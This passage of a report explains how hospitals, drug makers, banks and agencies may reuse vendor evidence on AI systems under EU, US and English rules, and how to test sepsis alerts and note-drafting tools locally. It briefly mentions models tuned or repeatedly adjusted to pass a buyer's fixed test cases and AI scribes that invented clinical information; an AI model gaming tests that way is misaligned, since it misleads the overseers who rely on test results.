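European inspectors judge medicine factories against a guide to good manufacturing practice. Its Annex 11 covers computerised systems. Under the current version, from 2011, companies should review the documents that come with off-the-shelf software and use a risk assessment to decide whether to audit the supplier. In July 2025, European regulators and PIC/S, the inspectors' association, published a much longer draft of Annex 11 and a draft Annex 22 on AI. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) attributes the update to the spread of digital technology and AI in medicine manufacturing.

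Six clauses of the draft Annex 11 determine how a company can use a vendor's work. "Qualification" here means showing that a system is properly installed and works as it should.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | Stay fully responsible for outsourced work, keep the evidence and show it to inspectors |
| 7.1 | Meet the same requirements even if it relies on a vendor's qualification |
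| 7.2 | Audit or thoroughly assess the vendor, in proportion to risk, and decide whether to use its work instead of repeating it |
| 7.3 | Supervise the vendor against agreed service levels and performance measures |
| 7.4 | Have the documents accessible at its own site, and be able to explain them |
| 7.5 | Have a contract or procedure that covers documents, reporting, audits and help during inspections |

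Clause 7.2 saves a company time. Suppose a vendor has tested 300 functions of a laboratory system, and the company uses 80 of them. After a satisfactory assessment, the company could accept the vendor's results for most of the 80 and test only the few that depend on its own settings or could harm patients. Without an assessment, it would have no basis for accepting any of the vendor's results.

Clause 7.4 limits how much a small company can leave to others. The vendor may help explain the documents, but an inspector will question the company. A quality manager who can only say "the vendor tested it" is in much the same position as the staff of Purolea, the Michigan drug maker, who did not know enough to question what the company's AI agents had written.

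The draft Annex 22 adds a rule for AI. Under clause 2.2, the company must have and review the documents on a model's training, validation and testing, even when a supplier did all the work. A certificate would not meet this requirement, because it contains none of that information. A company should agree with the supplier on access to the documents before signing the contract.

### The proposed bar on language models

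The draft Annex 22 would also keep some kinds of AI out of critical work, meaning work that directly affects patient safety, medicine quality or data integrity. In such work, companies should not use generative AI or large language models, models that keep learning while in operation, or models that can give different outputs for the same input. In less critical work, a qualified person would have to make sure that a language model's outputs were suitable. No vendor evidence could lift the bar on critical uses, because it depends on the type of model and not on how well it performs.

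It is still undecided whether the final Annex 22 will keep the draft's bar on language models in critical processes. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* has closed to comments. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a report from a software company, found no adopted text as of August 2026, and the annex was still a draft in November. Inspectors therefore cannot cite the bar as a current requirement, but a company that builds a critical process around a language model now may have to rebuild it later.

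The bar fits poorly with how the industry has approached software. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, publishes *GAMP 5*, a widely used guide to validating computer systems. *GAMP 5* advises companies to match their effort to the risk and to make full use of the work suppliers have already done. Under that approach, a language model with strong checks around it might be acceptable in a critical task, while a simpler model without them might not. Regulators also have a reasonable case, because if a model can give different answers to the same question, a company can't be sure that it will keep passing a test it has passed once. An ISPE-style assessment would have to address this, for example by running every test case many times.

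### Software assurance in the United States

The FDA takes a more permissive approach to the software that device makes use in their factories and quality systems. In September 2025, it issued final guidance on "computer software assurance" for this software, which excludes software that is itself a medical device, such as a diagnostic tool. A company first writes down what it will use each software function for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that makes the device less safe. If so, the function carries "high process risk" and needs more rigorous testing. Otherwise, lighter checks may be enough, such as letting an experienced employee try the software without a detailed script. The company then records what it did and why.

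A company may start from the vendor's own validation work and add only what is missing. For some low-risk functions, the vendor's work may be all it needs. Suppose a maker of heart valves buys two AI tools, one that sorts incoming emails by department and one that decides whether a weld passes inspection. For the email sorter, it could review the vendor's test summary, record its reasons and stop. For the weld tool, it would have to supplement the vendor's tests by trying the tool on its own welds, including defective ones.

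This guidance is not binding, so a company may choose another method, but a regulation requires it to validate such software.

Under 21 CFR 211.84, an American drug maker may accept a supplier's test report on an ingredient instead of running every test itself if it meets two conditions. It must run at least one test to confirm that the ingredient is what the label claims, and it must check the supplier's results at suitable intervals to establish that they are reliable. Purolea did not meet the second condition. The rule doesn't apply to AI models, but an organisation could adapt it by running its own short test before accepting a vendor's results and repeating some of the vendor's tests from time to time.

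### Hospitals in England

England has two matching safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. Each requires a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Each also requires two main documents. A *hazard log* lists the ways the software could contribute to patient harm and the controls for each. A *safety case* sets out the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

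The hospital obtains the manufacturer's safety case and hazard log and uses them as the basis for its own. It doesn't have to rediscover the hazards that the manufacturer found, but it must add those that come from its own staff, settings and other software. For a tool that drafts visit notes, the two sets of entries might look like this:

| Hazard | Who should list it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
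| The tool leaves out an allergy mentioned in the consultation | Manufacturer | Highlight allergies for the doctor to confirm |
| The tool mishears a drug name | Manufacturer | Check names against a drug dictionary |
| Temporary doctors leave before they have signed their notes | Hospital | Block the end of a shift until someone signs them |
| The local connection files a note under the wrong patient | Hospital | Test with invented patients who have similar names |

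A manufacturer could hardly be expected to know about the last two. The pair of standards is therefore a good model for splitting work, since there is a reason for each side's share. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies both standards to AI note-writing tools.

The standards have weaknesses. They cover hazard management but set no minimum accuracy for an AI system. The accompanying guidance offers a five-by-five matrix for rating hazards, which has the faults of any risk matrix. A small clinic may lack a clinician with the training and time to act as safety officer, although it can share one with other organisations or pay for outside help.

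Both standards are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 for the publicly funded care they cover. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government powers to apply information standards directly to IT suppliers. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check which version its contract names. The quickest way to test a vendor is to ask for its DCB0129 safety case, which is a basic requirement for selling clinical software to the NHS.

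### The European Union's AI law

The EU's AI Act also splits duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit scoring, recruitment and emergency patient triage, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A deployer can rely on this assessment without repeating it. For most uses on the law's list, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. For medical devices, an approved outside body usually takes part. A bank and a hospital could therefore both receive a declaration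 of conformity, but only the hospital's would follow an outside review. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace either kind of assessment, and European standards bodies are writing separate standards to support the law.

The deployer must still:

- use the system as its instructions describe
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
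- watch how the system works, and suspend it and tell the provider if it may be dangerous
- keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, if it controls them

The provider of a credit-scoring tool has to supply instructions that explain its accuracy and known limits, and the bank must show that it followed them. If the instructions describe tests on salaried borrowers and the bank uses the tool for farmers with irregular incomes, the provider's assessment gives the bank little protection. A bank can meet its duty to monitor the tool by following the governance rules it already has under financial law.

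Before first using a system, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. In similar cases, they may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This is one of the clearest permissions to reuse vendor work in any of these regimes, but it depends on how similar the cases are. An assessment of a benefits tool for a large city might not cover the groups most at risk in a rural district.

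A deployer can also accidentally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants may have to do the conformity assessment itself, because the vendor never assessed the chatbot for recruitment. Listing excluded uses in the intended-use statement helps prevent this.

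The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the law and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. After that, a deployer that breaks its duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

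### Federal agencies in the United States

American federal agencies must follow OMB's Memo 25-21 when a use of AI counts as high-impact. The memo covers veterans' hospitals, for example. Before an agency starts such a use, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected conditions and complete a written impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the people who run it, maintain suitable human oversight and give the people affected a way to appeal.

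OMB also requires an agency that can't see a system's code, model or data to test it another way, such as by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and receiving the results. The second method lets the agency use the vendor's staff and equipment while choosing the cases itself, but the vendor could tune the system to those cases. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping the correct answers to itself and using new cases each time.

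Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, with a written explanation, for instance if meeting it would increase overall risk. The memo doesn't bind private companies, but a vendor that wants federal customers will have to support this testing.

### Where the rules agree, and where they are silent

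| Rules | Vendor work the organisation may use | What it must still do | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Model documents, and validation by outsiders | Understand the model and compare results with outcomes | Non-binding |
| Draft EU annexes 11 and 22 | Qualification work, after an assessment of the vendor | Review and explain the documents | Drafts |
| FDA software assurance | Validation work, which may suffice for low risk | Judge the use and its risk | Guidance on a binding duty |
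| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Safety case and hazard log | Write its own safety case | Mandatory in England |
| EU AI Act | Conformity assessment | Oversee, monitor and control input data | Law, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| OMB Memo 25-21 | Tests that the vendor runs on the agency's cases | Assess impact, test and monitor | Binding on federal agencies |

All six regimes let an organisation reuse some vendor work, but the organisation remains responsible for how it uses a system. Regulators most readily accept the vendor's work on matters that are the same for every customer, such as a model's design. They leave the organisation to handle whatever depends on its own people, data and decisions.

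None of these regulators names a certificate that ends the organisation's duties. They also don't say how many local cases a test must include or set a general age limit for a vendor's test results. Each organisation has to decide these points and be ready to defend its decisions.

The rules are least helpful when a vendor refuses to share its documents. A drug maker covered by the draft Annex 22 would have to find another product or do without. A bank could instead compare outputs with outcomes, and federal agencies under OMB's rules could use their own test cases. But if a hospital cannot yet compare a sepsis alert with outcomes and the vendor will not share its tests, the hospital would have no evidence to support the alert.

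The example hospital is not a bank, a drug maker, a federal agency or part of the NHS, so it has different legal duties, but it can easily borrow from the rules for these organizations. It could ask Alder Records, the vendor of its visit-note tool, for a hazard log like the one in England. When the contract is up for renewal, it could add the draft Annex 11 terms on documents and audits. It could also ask Alder to run 50 invented consultations through the tool, as OMB allows, and then grade the notes itself.

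### The burden on small users

Small organisations object that such duties assume staff and bargaining power they don't have. A community bank may depend on one "core provider" for its accounts, payments and much of its other software. Changing provider can take years, so the bank can't easily threaten to leave over a missing validation report. Regulators accept part of this objection. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators found core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks.

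Larger banks complain as well. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report from several industry groups, objects that examiners apply the guidance on suppliers inconsistently. It also asks how far a bank must supervise its suppliers' own suppliers, which matters for AI products built on another company's model. The inconsistency may also make "non-binding" less reassuring to a small bank than it should be. If one examiner treats a recommendation as optional and another writes up failure to follow it as a weakness, a cautious manager will follow every recommendation.

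Regulators most often respond by letting small organisations do less. Examples include the $30 billion threshold, the end of any expectation of yearly validation, and the Federal Reserve's proposal for a separate guide to supplier risk for the community banks it supervises. In the EU, the AI Act provides for a standard questionnaire to simplify rights assessments, as well as the lower cap on fines. These measures reduce paperwork, but they don't make a bad scorecard safer. A small bank mostly outside the guidance is still liable for its loans, and it now has less official advice on how to check the model behind them.

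A second approach is to check each vendor once for all its customers. The FDIC has discussed a new body that would certify technology suppliers that pass voluntary checks. Lucy (2026), in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, described the talks with trade groups in August as early. According to *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a paper on the plan, it is expected to lead to standard packages of evidence, fewer repeated requests from individual banks, and assessment costs shared among many customers. The law firm Clark Hill says the body would also monitor certified suppliers to make sure they still met its standards.

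A certificate would suit questions that have the same answer at every bank, such as whether a supplier encrypts its data or has tested its model for obvious faults. Banks could use it as part of their own risk management, but they would still have to do the rest. The new body would not know, for example, whether a scorecard works for farmers in one county. The certificate's value would also depend on who chooses and pays the assessors. If suppliers chose their own, the assessors would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

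Regulators could also supervise the vendors directly. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) says that American regulators have usually held each bank responsible for overseeing its suppliers. In November 2025, the OCC (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with contracts, fees and checks on suppliers, and what it could do to reduce the burden. Covington read the request as a sign of possible interest in regulating the suppliers' services more directly. The regulators' September proposal on core providers would also move toward more direct regulation.

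Of these replies, direct supervision best addresses the lack of bargaining power, because a regulator can demand documents that a bank with 40 employees cannot. It would take the longest to introduce, and would cover AI vendors only if regulators considered them important enough to supervise. Until then, a small bank can concentrate on recording what the model predicted and what its borrowers then did, which doesn't require the vendor's cooperation.

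## Testing a system in the organisation's own setting

A hospital, like a bank, can compare a system's predictions with what happened. It can run the system on old patient records, or run it in the background on current patients without showing clinicians the predictions. This takes a lot of staff time, and it would be unnecessary if systems usually performed as well elsewhere as they did in vendors' tests.

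### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model that predicts sepsis from Epic, the medical record software company. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

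The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but Singh's team measured 0.63.

The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), yet it missed 67% of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of its alerts were correct. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

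Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team, while nurses and attending physicians would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and pointed to the 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

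The point about the 183 patients is fair, since even a weak model can help some people. The argument about thresholds is less convincing. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so a different threshold would have left it at 0.63, and a higher one would have missed at least as many cases. If tuning matters as much as Epic said, a hospital can't rely on the vendor's figures until it has tuned the model and tested the result.

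Epic and Singh's team had defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic counted patients whose hospital had billed for sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. Singh's team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

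### Systems that did better elsewhere

Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then checked how many of its alerts at that score were correct.

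| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for this version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they held up reasonably well. The new version also scored higher at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But the right threshold varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. Using Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and perhaps far fewer.

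All four health systems had tuned the model first, so these results don't show how it performs as delivered. A hospital should also check which version it has. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

Epic's model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so the result also depends on whether the tester judges it once per patient, by the highest score during the stay, or judges every score separately. Wong and colleagues did both, and the table shows their results per patient. When they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was only 0.75 to 0.86, and 2% to 4% of alerts were right. These figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert at once will experience. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model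 of Sepsis* notes that many researchers judge such models per patient, so a hospital should ask which method the vendor used.

Some systems have performed well in a new setting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke, a university health system, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system. Across about 205,000 visits, the model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, notes that such results remain uncommon.

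### Note-drafting tools

Results for generative tools vary just as much. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five standard primary care visits and had 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). According to The Hospitalist, the tools performed worst when there was background noise and when clinicians wore masks.

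An outpatient trial had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but they scored slightly lower than the clinicians' notes for accuracy.

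The kind of patient can matter too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of one AI product with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Quality was similar for adults but lower for children. A vendor's excellent results with adults in quiet rooms are weak evidence of how its product will perform in a noisy emergency department that also treats children.

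### Why results change between sites

Differences in patients are one reason a model's performance varies between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of the original model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 visits. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. The new version also did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist centres. This is encouraging for small hospitals, but none of the four health systems was a small rural hospital, and there is little research on them. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found only 26 studies in about 15 years, none of which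 trained, tested or used generative AI in a rural setting.

A hospital's daily routines also affect how many cases a system can catch. Epic's new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total. The share removed could be even higher at a hospital that sends blood to an outside laboratory at night.

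Who receives the output also matters, as Epic's reply about rapid response teams implies. Published research rarely covers this. Of the 275 publications that Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 13 included measures of workflow and only 20 reported results for separate groups of patients.

Finally, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it flags only 10% of those who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

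| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| **Share of alerts that are right** | **47%** | **14%** |

The general formula is

*share right = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))*

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is the share of patients with the condition. For hospital B to match A's 47%, the specificity would have to rise to about 98%.

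The share of alerts that are correct depends on the model's specificity as well as the sepsis rate, so a hospital with less sepsis can still have more accurate alerts. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher share of correct alerts, because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. A hospital therefore has to measure both the sepsis rate and the specificity on its own patients.

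### A low-cost test in order

The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S is a useful model for a local test because it covers test design in more detail than most guidance. It is meant for medicine factories and is not yet in force, but a hospital can use the same steps.

Suppose the vendor of the example hospital's sepsis alert offers a new version. The hospital has 2,000 inpatients a year, about 40 of whom develop sepsis. It could divide the 160 hours for a full check like this:

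| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the vendor's evidence | 8 |
| Update the intended-use statement and set the acceptance criteria | 12 |
| Choose past patients and establish who had sepsis | 60 |
| Run the new version on their records and compare it with the old one | 20 |
| Run the new version silently | 24 |
| Analyse the results, including subgroups | 12 |
| Watch how nurses respond once the alert is live | 16 |
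| Decide and write the record | 8 |

**Intended use.** Under clause 3 of the draft, an expert in the work describes the data the system will receive, including rare variations and likely errors, and divides it into subgroups where that makes sense. At the hospital, a senior ward nurse could do this with someone from IT, choosing medical and surgical patients as the subgroups because fever and a fast pulse are common after an operation. Choosing subgroups in advance matters because comparing enough groups afterwards will turn up a difference by chance.

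**Acceptance criteria.** An acceptance criterion is the result a system must reach in a test, and clause 4.2 requires the expert to fix it before testing begins. Otherwise, a team that hoped for 70% and got 66% may persuade itself that 65% was always enough. The old version caught 65% of sepsis patients in time, and the draft expects a replacement to do at least as well. The hospital decides that the new version must:

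- catch at least 70% of sepsis patients before anyone orders a blood culture or antibiotics
- catch at least 60% in each subgroup
- raise no more than eight alerts for each patient it catches

The timing condition avoids the flaw in Epic's original figures, but it may be slightly unfair to the new version because the old alert was already prompting some of those orders.

Under clause 5, test data should represent the full intended use and be large enough for reliable results, with carefully verified answers and a reason for every exclusion. Nobody should have used the data to develop the model (clause 6). If the vendor tuned the new version on the hospital's records up to the end of 2023, the hospital has to test it on later ones. Records created after the vendor finished the model are the safest, because they didn't exist when it was trained.

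PIC/S also wants developers to have no access to the test data, and it wants a log of when and how often anyone used the data. Without a log, a vendor could keep adjusting a model until it passed the same test. If an organisation is too small to separate developers from staff with access to the test data, a person who has seen the data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

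Three years of the hospital's records cover about 6,000 patients, far too many to review by hand. A database search for patients with a blood culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure finds the likely sepsis cases. A clinician then reads 200 charts at 15 minutes each, including the likely cases and some patients who died or went to intensive care without a sepsis diagnosis, since missed cases are most likely among them. A second clinician independently checks 40 of the charts, which brings the total to 60 hours.

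*AI as an intervention* describes a silent trial as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. Such a trial can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* cites a model whose AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in its first silent trial. After its developers fixed the problems, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent trials vary widely and that formal guidance is lacking.

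In three months, the hospital would see about 500 inpatients but only about ten with sepsis, too few to measure the catch rate. The silent run is still long enough to check the connections. Suppose the new version flagged 10% of patients in the old records, so the hospital expects about 50 alerts, but it gets 21. The IT staff discover that the software has been ignoring the result of one test because a new laboratory machine labels that test differently, a fault that no certificate or vendor test could have revealed.

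**Subgroup results.** On the old records, the new version meets the overall target but not the one for surgical patients.

| | Sepsis patients | Old version caught | New version caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 90 | 59 (66%) | 75 (83%) |
| Surgical | 30 | 19 (63%) | 17 (57%) |
| All | 120 | 78 (65%) | 92 (77%) |

The system raised 600 alerts, or 6.5 for each patient it caught, which is within the limit. The surgical result is uncertain, because 17 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between 39% and 73%. But the hospital has no evidence that the new version is better for surgical patients.

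The hospital fixes the laboratory connection, repeats a short silent run and switches on the new version for medical patients only. It keeps the old version for surgical patients while the vendor looks into the difference. Clause 7 requires a company to investigate and justify any missed criterion, departure from the plan or unused test data, and to keep the test data along with the results. A few pages would be enough for the hospital, as long as they include the software version, the dates of the records, the criteria, the results and the reason for using different versions for the two groups.

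An agent also needs a pilot after the silent run. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends one with limited privileges, human approval and a tested fallback.

### How many cases are enough

If a test of *n* outputs finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 outputs, that limit is about 1%. If the test finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need roughly 475 outputs with only one error to bring it back to 1%.

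How precisely a test measures a catch rate depends on how many of the patients have the condition. If 2% of inpatients develop sepsis, a test needs about 2,500 inpatients to include 50 cases. If the system catches 40 of the 50, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The table also shows how often a poor system, one that catches only 60% of cases, would pass a 70% criterion by luck.

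| Cases in the test | Likely true rate if the system catches 80% | Chance that the poor system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 25% |
| 40 | 65% to 90% | 13% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 10% |
| 120 | 72% to 86% | Under 2% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | Under 1% |

If the example hospital tested on one year of cases, it would have a one-in-eight chance of approving the poor system. Three years of cases would reduce that chance to under 2%. Going from 120 cases to 200 would help much less, at least for the overall result. The main reason to use more cases is to test subgroups, since each needs enough cases of its own.

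### What to do with too few cases

Similar organisations can pool their results without exchanging patient records. Wong and colleagues had each health system run the same analysis on its own data and then combined the results. Small hospitals could share even less, such as a table showing the number of sepsis patients in each subgroup, how many of them the system caught, and how many alerts it raised.

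If five hospitals pool 40 cases each and the system catches 160 of the 200, the pooled rate is 80%, with a range of 74% to 85%. But each hospital should also look at its own figure. The system might catch 34 of 40 cases at each of four hospitals and only 24 of 40 at the fifth. The fifth hospital's range would be 45% to 74%, compared with 79% to 90% for the other four together. That hospital might have put its 60% down to bad luck if it had tested alone, but the comparison gives it good reason to look for a local cause.

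Pooling has produced results that a single site could not. The comparison of four health systems showed how much the right threshold varies, and the comparison of nine hospitals linked the original model's weakness to sicker patients. Both involved large organisations with their own researchers, so it is less clear how well pooling would work for hospitals that have none.

A shared testing service can do the work once for many users. The veterans' study is a good example, because it put 11 products through the same five visits and compared them with clinicians. Ontario's experience shows how such a service can go wrong. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors of note-drafting tools the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*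 (2026) describes what they found in the 20 products the agency approved:

- 9 invented information, such as a referral nobody had mentioned
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed
- 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording

The test needed only two recordings to expose serious faults, but the agency gave the results almost no weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. The agency set no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero and still win approval.

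Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times. A product that gets the drug right in 70% of runs has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in three attempts. The auditor recommended live demonstrations and minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and to consider demonstrations, but defended its overall weighting.

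According to JMIR, some doctors objected to the auditor's findings. They argued that physicians are expected to review the notes, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. The products may well have improved since then. The review argument is weaker because reviewers miss some errors, and it doesn't explain why a buyer would give accuracy so few points.

If neither pooling nor a shared service is available, the hospital can limit use to patients for whom it has enough evidence, as it did with the sepsis alert. It can also have someone review every output until it has enough cases. This suits visit notes, but reviewing a sepsis alert's outputs would not find the cases it missed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* suggests relying on wider national or regional tests for rare conditions and recording the uncertainty in writing. It also argues that vendors should supply ready-made tools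 for local testing, and that hospitals that can't test a system safely should question whether to use it at all. Refusing an alert that could save lives could also harm patients, so a small hospital should ask for the tools before refusing the system.

### Testing a language model whose outputs vary

A sepsis model normally gives the same score for the same data, but a language model may write a different note each time from the same recording. The draft Annex 22 would exclude such models from critical work but lets companies apply its principles to them elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled an expert workshop on the draft for mid-2026.

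The example hospital could test its visit-note tool by generating five notes from each of 60 acted consultations. With acted consultations, it does not need to use patients' recordings. Before the test, a doctor lists the facts each note must contain, such as drugs, doses and allergies, because omissions are easy to overlook. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it tested.

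PIC/S discourages using generative AI to create test data or the correct answers, and the hospital should follow that advice. Consultations written by a language model might be tidier than real conversations. Some of the actors should interrupt each other, wear masks or speak with the accents common among local patients, and some should perform with the usual noise of a ward in the background.

Repeating each test consultation shows how consistent the tool is. Suppose it writes the wrong dose in one in five notes about a particular visit. Checking a single note would catch the fault 20% of the time, checking five would catch it 67% of the time, and checking ten, 89%. For a fact that could injure a patient if wrong, the acceptance criterion should therefore be a correct answer in every run, not on average.

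Repeats are less informative than new consultations, however. Five notes from one recording tend to share the same errors, so the 300 notes can't count as 300 separate cases. A common correction is

*effective number = total notes ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

where *m* is the number of notes per consultation and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 notes are worth only about 100. A test without errors would then put the true rate below about 3% instead of 1%. With the same 300 notes, the hospital could learn more about the overall error rate from 150 consultations with two notes each, but acting out 150 visits would take much longer.

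To avoid Ontario's problem, the hospital should run the tool itself, keep the recordings private and grade every note the tool produces. It should also record the model version and settings. The graders should not be the doctors who use the tool every day. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors audited a random sample of their own notes. This takes little effort, but they may overlook the same errors they missed when they signed the notes. If the graders also receive some notes written by people, without knowing which is which, the hospital learns whether the tool's notes are worse than the ones they replace.

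The test takes 70 of the full check's 120 hours, at 45 minutes of staff time per consultation and five minutes per note. The hospital could save most of the 45 hours spent acting out consultations by sharing recordings with its neighbours, as long as none of them passes the recordings to a vendor.

The pattern of errors can be more useful than their number. Suppose six of the 300 notes contain a serious error. If they come from six different consultations, the problem is general, and the hospital will depend on doctors to catch the tool's mistakes. If all six come from two noisy consultations, the hospital can keep the tool out of noisy rooms and test that restriction with a few more recordings.

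## Deciding what vendor evidence replaces, and when to look again

The example hospital lacks the resources to repeat work its vendors have already done well. But no vendor document can prove a statement as broad as "this system is safe to use here". It is easier to split the statement into eight narrower claims and judge the vendor's evidence for each.

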